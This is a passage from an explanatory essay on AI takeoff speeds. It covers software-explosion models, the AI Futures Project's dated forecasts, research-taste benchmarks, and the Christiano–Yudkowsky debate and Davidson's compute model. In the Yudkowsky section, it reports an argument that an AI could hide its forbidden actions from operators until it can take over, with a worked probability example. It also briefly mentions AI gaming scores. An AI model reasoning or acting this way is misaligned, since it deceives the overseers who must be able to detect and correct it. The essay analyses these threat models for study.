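| Both kinds of progress are fast enough for a software intelligence explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and the data are too poor to support a precise probability. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

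The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest single source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Measurements of this rate differ by a factor of more than ten. One estimate, based on the prices of models whose weights anyone can download, is that the computing needed for a fixed score on a science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. For another estimate, researchers retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. The gain that did not depend on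 scale was only about 2.6-fold over that period, or 9% a year. At that rate *r* would be about 0.1, and progress would slow quickly.

This makes Davidson's point about scale much more important. Efficiency may improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion if AI researchers can keep finding large gains without larger training runs. But if most gains come from methods that help only as training runs grow, a company with a fixed stock of chips will soon run short of gains.

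Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which probably makes an explosion look more likely than it is. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than the best people at choosing what to research, which has the opposite effect. Because the model always reserves some tasks for people, it can't describe what happens after AI takes over all of them.

### The AI Futures Model and its changing dates

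The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, turned similar ideas into dated forecasts. Its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, simulates how AI speeds up coding and research, and how this affects later AI. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and, more recently, Brendan Halstead each choose their own values for the uncertain inputs, so one model produces several forecasts. The forecasters use three main milestones on the way to superintelligence:

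- An *Automated Coder* is AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. It is a demanding version of human-level AI.

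The forecasts have moved earlier three times since the first version. The dates in the table are medians unless the table gives a probability. Those from August onward assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
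| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates overall; a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 (all the forecasters); a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

The first version used METR's time horizons to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that progress in programming had been faster than expected. Kokotajlo's forecast moved partly because new measurements led him to cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. It also moved because he was impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and decided that an Automated Coder would need to complete year-long tasks 80% of the time, rather than three-year tasks.

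Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. This points to an Automated Coder in May 2028.

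The August version also accounted for the time needed to train new models before anyone can use better algorithms. This made takeoff somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one, as one would expect from Forethought's argument about generation time.

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. This is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

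The forecasters then tried several ways of predicting when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending reports from staff about how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
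- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027. The date becomes later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2-fold in May 2026.

Most of these methods point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Several rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either could shift several dates at once. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The earliest date comes from a model that had just failed to predict the most important observation. Lifland and his colleagues looked for the reason it failed but reached no strong conclusions. They therefore have good reason to expect faster progress than they did in August, but much less reason to trust a date to within a few months.

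A rougher method gives a longer period between full automation of coding and superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, this period lasts about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

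### Whether AI can judge research

The forecasts depend heavily on *research taste*, the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to reach the same result effectively has twice as much computing power.

In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured taste using eight unpublished research tasks with fixed goals. The AI being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate coding AI runs the experiments so that programming skill does not affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a high-end H100 chip. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task.

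The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. That estimate is based on only eight tasks, and its margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 this measure has doubled about every three months for the leading models, compared with every 14 months before. But Sherburn found no such acceleration when measuring the models' final scores instead. The result is strong evidence that AI can match experts at designing experiments, and weaker evidence that its research taste is improving faster than before.

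TasteVal gives the AI a problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether the AI can tell which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals, and Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs with fairly clear preferences. They estimated that human researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The test treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so an AI with better judgement than theirs would score lower for it. Even so, the two tests suggest that AI is much further ahead on judgements it can check by running an experiment than on those it can't.

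*AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), modifies the November forecast to show what this difference could mean. In this version, AI researchers test ideas in small experiments and then try the best one at full scale. The usefulness of the result depends on two kinds of judgement. The first is whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large model, which researchers can check by training one. The second, which ronbodkin calls *validity*, is whether a better score reflects anything of real value. This is harder to check because an AI may learn to raise the score without becoming more useful.

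The AI Futures Model assumes that AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If taste is normally distributed among human researchers, that would take an average researcher to about the top one in 700. In ronbodkin's model, judgement about large-scale results improves at this rate, but validity improves by only half a standard deviation, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If validity also improved by three standard deviations, TED-AI would arrive 20 months earlier, in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027.

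No measurement supports the figure of half a standard deviation, and TASTE tested only how good AI's judgement is, not how fast it improves. The delay is fairly short because AI keeps improving at everything else, which speeds up the whole process, including the slow improvement in validity. But this assumes AI can keep improving its judgement inside the company. ronbodkin cites an argument by the writer Tom Reed that, outside programming, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor would probably expect, faster research inside AI companies would not remove the delay, which could last much longer than 20 months.

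## The argument that weaker AI transforms the world first

If companies automate AI research soon, everyone else may have only a few years before human-level AI arrives. Christiano expects those years to be turbulent, because he thinks AI that falls a little short of human level will be nearly as disruptive. In 2018 Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post that accompanied *Takeoff Speeds*, reduced the case to two premises:

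1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to build.
2. The slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect on the world.

If both are true, human-level AI will arrive in a world that is already changing very fast.

Hardly anyone denies that worse versions of a technology come first. In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky brought up Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, which he thought had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered the first version almost useless and expected each later one to be somewhat better. He thought the chance of a sudden jump depends on whether developers build the first version of a technology before or after the point when it would be a very big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before.

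The claim that the worse version matters is easier to doubt. Half a word processor is useless, and a nuclear bomb that can't sustain a chain reaction does far less than half the damage of one that can. Christiano believed that his argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. People had good physical reasons to expect a nuclear bomb to be a sudden jump, and he wrote that equally good reasons in the case of AI would persuade him, but he had not found any.

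### Why a slightly worse AI should be worth so much

Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the world first mainly because developers try to make AI useful. The qualities of a product that engineers work hard on tend to improve steadily, whereas those nobody is working on can change abruptly. He explains in the same way why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees, which evolution did not select for their ability to do science. If a simple change would make an AI ten times as useful, some company will probably have made it already.

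Christiano argued that the prospect of profit makes it more likely that weaker AI will transform the world first. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier to train one that could "merely radically transform the world". The owner of that earlier AI would have had six months of enormous profits.

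Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company is about to spend $20 billion on training a human-level AI. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it pays for human labour. Six months earlier, a rival could have spent $10 billion on an AI able to do only 2% of that labour. In six months, the rival's AI would do $500 billion worth of work. If the rival kept a tenth of that as profit, it would make $50 billion, five times what it spent. The rival would break even with an AI that could do 0.4% of the world's labour.

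This result depends on customers using the AI straight away. If they needed five months to fit it into their work, the rival would have only one month to profit from it and would earn about $8 billion, less than the $10 billion it spent. The example also assumes that $10 billion buys an AI that can do useful work. Investors will fund a profitable halfway stage if the technology allows one, but their money can't create one otherwise. The investment argument therefore shows that people would exploit a slightly worse AI, but not how good that AI would be.

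Christiano made the same argument about war. If an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, someone else could have gained a large military advantage earlier, while spending less, and used it to seize the project building that AI.

He also thought heavy investment would make sudden jumps rarer. Large improvements are easy to make in something that few people have worked on. He suspected this was why DeepMind's AlphaGo improved so quickly on earlier Go programs, many of which had only one programmer. He expected the industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research by the time human-level AI was close, leaving few easy gains for one company to find.

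### Christiano's answers to the case for a sudden change

Some people expect human-level AI to depend on a missing insight, or "secret sauce", that would turn mediocre AI into something far better. Christiano replied that few technologies have developed this way, and that earlier AI applications, which he considered the closest comparison, had depended fairly little on key insights. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that researchers may already have the essential algorithm and lack only the hardware to run it well. In that case, one would normally expect AI to improve gradually as hardware does.

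The record since then supports Christiano on this point. Scott Alexander reviewed an older forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that no new paradigm had displaced the existing approach to AI. He found that progress on long tasks sped up around 2024, when developers learned to improve answers by letting models compute for longer, but he did not consider this a new paradigm. Still, several years without a transforming insight don't rule one out next year.

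AI might also cross a threshold of generality, beyond which it could keep learning by itself until it mastered almost anything. This idea comes naturally to people who picture early AI as a person with a handicap that gradually disappears. Christiano expected developers to cross the threshold long before AI transformed the world. He reasoned that if generality is so valuable, developers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so the first general AI will be a poor one. He suspected, though his argument did not depend on it, that developers could have built such a system in 2018 and had not bothered because it would have been too slow to be useful.

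Christiano had less to say about the argument that understanding "clicks", which holds that an AI might go quickly from understanding very little to nearly everything because everything in the world is connected. He wrote that he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure whether there was anything in it.

Astral Codex Ten reports a more concrete version from the writer Gwern. Language models had become steadily better at predicting the next word in a text, but nobody could tell from their scores when they would become useful for a given task. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in other measures too, such as the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it, and he wanted critics who thought these were the wrong measures to suggest others. Predicting such measures makes his view easier to test, but steadily rising revenue could still hide a sudden gain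 in an ability that nobody is paying for, such as designing weapons.

Deployment lag is a more practical problem. Businesses can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, whereas a human-level AI might learn a job the way a new employee does. The economy might therefore gain little from AI until the human-level version arrives and spreads quickly. Christiano expected that there would be systems between these two, which would take an intermediate time to deploy. That seems likely, but such systems help his case only if businesses have time to deploy them. If a system takes a year to install and a much better one is due in six months, many businesses will wait.

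Christiano responded to the self-improvement argument by saying that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he added that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and that he saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

Suppose human researchers produce one unit of progress a year, and AI's contribution doubles annually. Total progress is 1.5 units a year one year before AI matches them, 2 when it matches them, and 3 a year later. If AI's contribution instead grows tenfold annually, the three figures are 1.1, 2 and 11. AI overtakes people at the same level of ability in both cases, but people get much less warning in the second. Christiano roughly guessed that AI's impact would double in about a year after its output became comparable to people's. Yudkowsky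 objected that a feedback loop can behave completely differently just above the point where it sustains itself.

AI Impacts was sceptical about self-improvement for a different reason. It argued that feedback loops are common, but very few grow fast enough or for long enough to dominate the world. It would have taken self-improvement more seriously if quantitative models had predicted very fast growth. Some models now do, if the returns to research are high enough.

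Christiano also expected a stage at which AI doubles the speed of AI research as a whole. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic fits this expectation, although Christiano meant the whole field, not one company. The one exception he named to his argument was if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. In that case, he thought a sudden takeoff very likely.

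One argument for fast takeoff is that a company can run a huge number of copies of an AI as soon as training ends, which could suddenly increase the number of expert minds in the world. Christiano replied that somebody would already be running many copies of a slightly worse AI. Easy copying can magnify a jump in quality, but it doesn't cause one. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player, which millions of people can install quickly but which is only slightly better than the players they already have.

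A leap might also come when AI takes over the last human task in a process, if the people doing it had been slowing the rest of the process. Christiano thought people would by then be adding modestly to output, so replacing them would change little. Some people argue that an AI must match a worker at every part of a job before it can replace them, and that by then it will be far better at most parts. AI Impacts replied that a new technology can usually assist workers before it replaces them, though less efficiently.

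In most of his answers, Christiano argues that an intermediate stage would come before the AI that is supposed to cause the jump. He gives good reasons to expect such a stage but says little about how long it would last. An AI that is mediocre at research could precede an excellent one by five years or by five weeks, and only in the first case would the world have much time to change.

Christiano gave an abrupt takeoff a one-in-three chance. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were close to agreeing with him, giving his prediction of a four-year doubling a 69% chance of coming true, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 account. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a jump convincing, but considered the question open.

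### The world he expects just before human-level AI

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano imagined that AI able to grow the economy by perhaps 50% a year would arrive before AI able to grow it by 100%. He thought years would probably separate the two, rather than months or decades. He expected that by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged, "crazy stuff" would already be happening and most people would probably be alarmed.

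In 2021 he described a more detailed scenario, in which Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Chip production would expand enormously, and manufacturers would bid up the prices of whatever they needed. Investors would value AI companies so highly that the companies could put a significant share of world output into research. He estimated that about $10 billion a year was then going to AI research and another $100 billion or so to computer hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions. The companies' revenues would probably be in the trillions too, but much of the investment would be a bet on future profits.

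The growth Christiano predicted could be very uneven. He expected steel production to stay about the same, or even fall, because manufacturers would put their new capacity into computers. Someone outside the AI and chip industries might notice rising prices before any increase in what they could buy.

In a fast-growing economy, a small lead would be worth much more than it is now. At 3% annual growth, a country 12 months ahead of an otherwise identical rival produces 3% more. At 50% growth it produces 50% more, which is equivalent to a lead of about 14 years at 3% growth. If output doubles every year, a 12-month lead is equivalent to about 23 years at 3%. The gradual view therefore doesn't rule out one company or country gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Its rivals would also have powerful AI, but their systems might be badly outclassed if they were a year behind.

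### Davidson's model of the final stretch

How long the intermediate stage lasts is largely a quantitative question, and Davidson built a model to answer it in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The model extends Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, which estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train a human-level AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson also took into account how AI would speed up AI research.

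The central quantity is *effective compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms let developers reach the same result with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten. The effective compute in the largest training run therefore depends on three things:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

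Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of intellectual tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable, that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it, and that there are enough chips to run all the copies required. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson admitted that starting at 20% was fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for 5% of tasks, and he thought AI might already be transforming the world by the time it could do 50%.

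Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. This puts numbers on Christiano's claim about slightly worse AI. An AI trained on somewhat less effective compute can still do most of the work if the gap in effective compute is large, but much less if it is small.

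Davidson then estimated how quickly developers would cross the gap:

- In a simple calculation without any help from AI, effective compute grows a little more than threefold a year on average. Multiplying it by 10,000 takes about eight years.
- A more careful model of human investment, with more of the obstacles to spending money quickly, raises this to about 12 years.
- Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy reduces it to about five.
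- Running the model many times with different plausible inputs gives a median of about three years, partly because large gaps are impossible if human-level AI turns out to be fairly easy to train.

AI has such a large effect because it speeds up its own development in several ways. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe how automating more tasks attracts more investment and speeds up hardware research, which makes computing cheaper. More investment and cheaper computing lead to better AI, which can automate still more tasks.

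The model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress, which could make takeoff shorter, and various delays in training and deploying AI, which could make it longer. Davidson used his judgement to adjust the results for both, which widened the model's range.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter than this | Model | Davidson's own estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
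| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

In round numbers, he gave a 10% chance that the step from 20% to 100% would take less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. These estimates assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2100, and he described them as "massively in flux".

In Davidson's model, takeoff is faster if human-level AI is easier to develop, because the gap is smaller and developers can cross much of it by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. When he tried a much lower estimate of the computing needed, his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from 25% to about 40%.

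Some of his inputs soon proved too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, whereas the research group Epoch AI measured 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which made training about three times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to about 2030. At the measured rate, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in just under four years without help from AI, half as long as in Davidson's simple calculation. However, the efficiency figure is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely.

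At the faster rate, half the money spent six months earlier would buy about 3.5 times less effective compute, counting only improvements in algorithms. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do the same number of additional tasks. With a 10,000-fold gap, the cheaper AI could still do about 89% of the tasks. With a tenfold gap, it could do about 57%, which would still be very valuable, but developers would cross the gap in less than a year. Christiano could therefore be right that a slightly worse AI is nearly as valuable, and the world could still have too little time to use it.

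Davidson's probabilities date from 2023. Since then, he has worked with Eth on software progress and has shifted moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Both developments make a short final stretch more likely than his original inputs implied.

The model can't show whether progress will be smooth, because it assumes that AI's abilities improve continuously with better algorithms and more computing power. It also measures what AI could do rather than what people use it for. Davidson expected the use of AI to take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% if developers managed to keep human-level AI under control, compared with three years for its abilities. He thought there was about a 15% chance that AI capable of disempowering humanity would arrive before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy.

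## The argument that the world changes little until late

Davidson thought it possible, though unlikely, that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive before AI had made much difference to the economy. Yudkowsky thinks something like this is the most likely outcome. He gave his reasons in a September 2021 response to *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano replied the same evening, and the transcript of their exchange came out that November.

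Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the end, because he thought it stays smooth even when parts of the economy change suddenly. But he thought an AI that built its own nanotechnology could break from the trend, because nothing would push it back. He also doubted Christiano's prediction that most people would already be alarmed by then. He complained that even during the Covid-19 pandemic, governments let drug regulators work slowly and did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

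In a comment on the published transcript, Yudkowsky summed up his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". Christiano also expected current trends to continue for a while, so the two could make the same short-term forecasts and still disagree completely about how the trends would end.

### Why a slightly worse AI might have little effect

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would probably come first, since people can nearly always find some kind of precursor in hindsight. But he called it "massively invalid" to conclude that its effects would be only slightly smaller. His three objections concerned the technology, the environment in which an AI acts, and self-improvement.

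Two systems can share most of their technology and still differ greatly in ability, so an AI with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one may have much less than 95% of its ability. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend of progress in Go. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now had 10% of Amazon's market value.

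Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much technology the precursors would share. His prediction was that whatever a world-ending AI could do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. This prediction avoids the objection about shared technology, but it concerns how abilities grow, so the existence of a precursor alone can't support it.

Yudkowsky's objection about the environment was that a plan that almost works may not be worth trying. An AI that could hide 95% of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious, to avoid being caught by its operators. An AI that was very confident of hiding everything would act, and it might arrive only two hours after the first.

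Such a threshold can be sharp. Suppose an AI needs to take 50 forbidden actions, and its operators will shut it down if they notice any of them. If it has a 95% chance of hiding each action, it has about an 8% chance of completing the plan. If it has a 99.9% chance of hiding each one, its chance of completing the plan is about 95%. A cautious AI would wait in the first case and go ahead in the second, even though its chance of hiding each action rose by less than five percentage points.

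Developers might also choose not to reveal what their AI can do. Yudkowsky imagined a project whose AI could design nanotechnology that was impressive but not good enough to save the world. The operators would keep it secret because demonstrating it would attract unwelcome attention.

The argument about concealment depends on the AI being patient and judging its chances well. An overconfident AI might act too early and warn people. Yudkowsky expected a weaker AI to partly understand the situation and avoid some actions its operators would disapprove of. The operators, he thought, would most likely mistake this for good behaviour. If they became alarmed and tried to fix the problem, he expected them to fail and somebody else to go ahead anyway.

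Even a patient AI would have no reason to hide every ability. It could conceal its plans for taking power while writing software that earned its owners billions. So thresholds of this kind can explain why a takeover might come without warning, but not why AI would have had little economic effect before it. Yudkowsky attributed that mainly to regulation and slow adoption.

He meant his examples to show that AI could have a close precursor with much less impact, and stressed that they were not predictions. They do show this, which refutes Christiano's inference if Christiano meant it to hold in every case. But they don't show how often such gaps occur or whether AI will have one.

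### The comparison with a chain reaction

Christiano had written that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre AI might come only a month earlier, or possibly an hour. He said that Christiano was assuming a small change in design produces a small change in results, and that feedback loops do not work that way. In a nuclear reactor, for example, neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 produce hugely different results. Yudkowsky used the Chicago reactor to make a similar point in an earlier post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*.

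The factor *k* works as it does in Yudkowsky's theory of reinvested thinking. If *k* is below 1, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1 / (1 − *k*) neutrons over the whole reaction. When *k* is 0.999, the total is about 1,000 and the reaction dies out, but when *k* is 1.001, the total grows without limit. Adding a little uranium is enough to raise *k* from 0.999 to 1.001.

But the difference takes many rounds to appear. After 1,000 rounds, each starting neutron has become 0.37 neutrons in the first case and 2.7 in the second. In a reactor the change looks sudden because many rounds happen every second. With *k* at 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 rounds. If AI research had the same factor and each round of improvement took an hour, the speed of progress would double every 29 days. If each round took a month, doubling would take 58 years. This is why the philosopher Toby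 Ord gives the generation time, the length of each round, a pivotal role in his analysis of intelligence explosions.

AI research with rounds that last months would therefore need a factor well above 1 to explode. The factor would probably have to climb to that level, and people might notice. Human researchers supply a steady stream of improvements, like a source of neutrons inside a reactor. If each improvement lets AI find half of another, and so on, *k* is 0.5 and total progress is twice what people would achieve alone. At 0.9, it is eventually ten times as much.

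Suppose people contribute one unit of progress a month, each round takes a month, and *k* rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.5. The table compares a rise over one year with a rise over ten years.

| | *k* rises over one year | *k* rises over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly progress at the start | 2 | 2 |
| Time until *k* reaches 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Monthly progress when *k* reaches 1 | 5 | 14 |
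| Monthly progress six months later | 38 | 24 |

In either case, progress does not jump when the factor passes 1. If the rise takes ten years, the research community sees five years of obvious acceleration before the loop can sustain itself. If it takes one year, they see six months of it, and progress speeds up more than sevenfold in the next six. So the comparison with a reactor is compatible with both views. The amount of warning depends on how quickly the factor rises and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky's figures of a month or an hour depend on a very fast rise, very short rounds, or both.

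By this rough measure, the twofold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic would put *k* at around 0.5. That looks more like the gradual rise Christiano describes than a sudden jump. But the estimate covers research at only one company, and Yudkowsky's main prediction was about the world economy, which could still grow at its usual rate while progress at a few companies accelerated.

AI research also differs from a reactor in ways that could support either side. An improved AI may be better at finding the next improvement, which would raise *k* faster, whereas neutrons do not make uranium much better at producing neutrons. But the remaining ideas may be harder to find, which would lower *k*.

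AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* raises another problem with the comparison. A nuclear explosion is sudden because it is a chain reaction, but older explosives used chain reactions too. Nuclear weapons were such a big advance because they used nuclear rather than chemical reactions. Similarly, a feedback loop could make an AI improve very quickly once it starts, but this does not show that the first AI with such a loop will be far ahead of every earlier system.

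### Why useful AI might barely affect output

Yudkowsky thought that regulation, bureaucracy and slow adoption would keep most of the benefits of early AI from showing up in output figures. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. If testing and approval take a year, an AI that designs the vaccine in an hour instead of a day shortens the whole process by less than 0.3%.

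He saw similar barriers almost everywhere. Flawless machine translation would not remove legal limits on trade and migration. AI could help build houses, but many places forbid building them. A company might even develop technology good enough for a true self-driving car, but the same technology would end the world a few years before regulators approved the car.

Yudkowsky argued that small improvements fail in the modern economy, and that only ideas clever enough to get around the rules succeed. His example was digital money. The authorities had shut out an earlier system called e-gold, so a 10% better version would have been useless, and only something as different as Bitcoin could succeed. He thought AI might likewise have little economic effect until it could overcome human institutions altogether. He allowed for exceptions in lightly regulated industries, and suggested that programming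 tools or AI companions could make a lot of money.

Christiano answered that there was plenty left to improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips, mining equipment and power lines. Some places might refuse to build these things, but he doubted that the whole world would. He also pointed out that AI could have large effects without most people adopting it. Google already accounted for about 1% of the US economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10–20%.

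If AI transforms only a small part of the economy, that part would have to grow very fast to meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. Suppose AI transforms a tenth of the economy and the rest grows by 3% a year. For total output to double in four years, that tenth would have to grow almost tenfold, or 77% a year. If AI transformed a fifth of the economy, that fifth would have to grow by 53% a year. Yudkowsky's barriers therefore make a four-year doubling much harder, but they would not stop a boom in chips and data centres. Such a boom could change politics and attract enormous investment long before output doubled.

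Regulatory barriers also make Yudkowsky's view harder to test. Towards the end of the conversation, Christiano said his main update was that Yudkowsky did not really expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a highly profitable AI, even if they could do so with one that ended the world. Christiano had hoped to compare their forecasts of AI revenue, because sudden advances ought to produce sudden profits. But if regulation can block the profits, steady revenue is consistent with both views.

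Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to finding a test of their disagreement when they discussed whether world output would grow by 10% in a year. Christiano thought this was very likely before the end, though perhaps too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve but said it was consistent with his model. If AI clearly caused such growth, he would accept that Christiano's forecast was starting to come true. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could not win a bet on this before the world ended.

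### The demand for a concrete story

Yudkowsky complained that people who expected a gradual takeoff never described the AI that was supposed to transform the economy. He invented a character called Simplicio, who insists that such an AI will exist but can't say what it is or why nobody builds a better one while it spreads.

His complaint implies that a four-year doubling depends on several conditions. The AI must be general enough to affect most of the economy, but not general enough to build a much better AI. Businesses must adopt it quickly. Then four years must pass without any company developing something more dangerous. Christiano argued that the first general AI would be weak, which Yudkowsky found very plausible. But a weak general AI could become a strong one if its developers gave it 100 times as much computing power, and Christiano's argument did not imply that this would take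 five years.

Half as a joke, Yudkowsky described his own scenario, in which someone uses an advanced language model to persuade voters on Twitter to support open borders and building more houses. This doubles world output over four years, while researchers are still working on the AI that kills everyone. He wrote "SO WHAT" about the boom because it would not save anybody.

Christiano gave a more concrete account that evening. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming before the end. Trillions of dollars would then flow into AI and chips. Yudkowsky said that spending and revenue on this scale sounded nearly "prohibited" by his model. Christiano's account meets the demand for a story about what AI would do and who would pay for it, but it does not explain why the boom would last long enough for output to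 double when the coding assistants would also be helping to build their successors.

Christiano's strongest reply concerned the dangerous AI itself. He argued that if an AI could improve itself enough to take over in a day, then a system that existed years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have taken over first. The same argument applies to the system that needs a month, and repeating it leads back to a slow process that people would have noticed. The argument is good if self-improvement merely gets faster as AI gets better, but it fails if self-improvement dies out below some level of capability, because the earlier system might then never become able to take over.

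Yudkowsky imagined the decisive system as a "weird powerful prototype" that nobody had yet put to much use. It might be the first AI to find a core of general ability, or the first whose self-improvement passed the critical point. Christiano called these models of AI development "bonkers" and wanted to bet against them. He thought if such prototypes were common, some should already have gone straight from doing nothing to doing something valuable. He accepted that a single project may suddenly start working when its engineers learn a new trick, but argued that the leading projects had already used the easy tricks. He would be surprised to see a project spend $1 billion and then bring in $100 billion a year.

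Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether anyone could measure the progress of AI research. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing a fixed task requires, or how good the results are for a fixed investment. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but might be unrelated to anything important. Without an agreed measure, they could not settle whether AI would overtake human researchers gradually.

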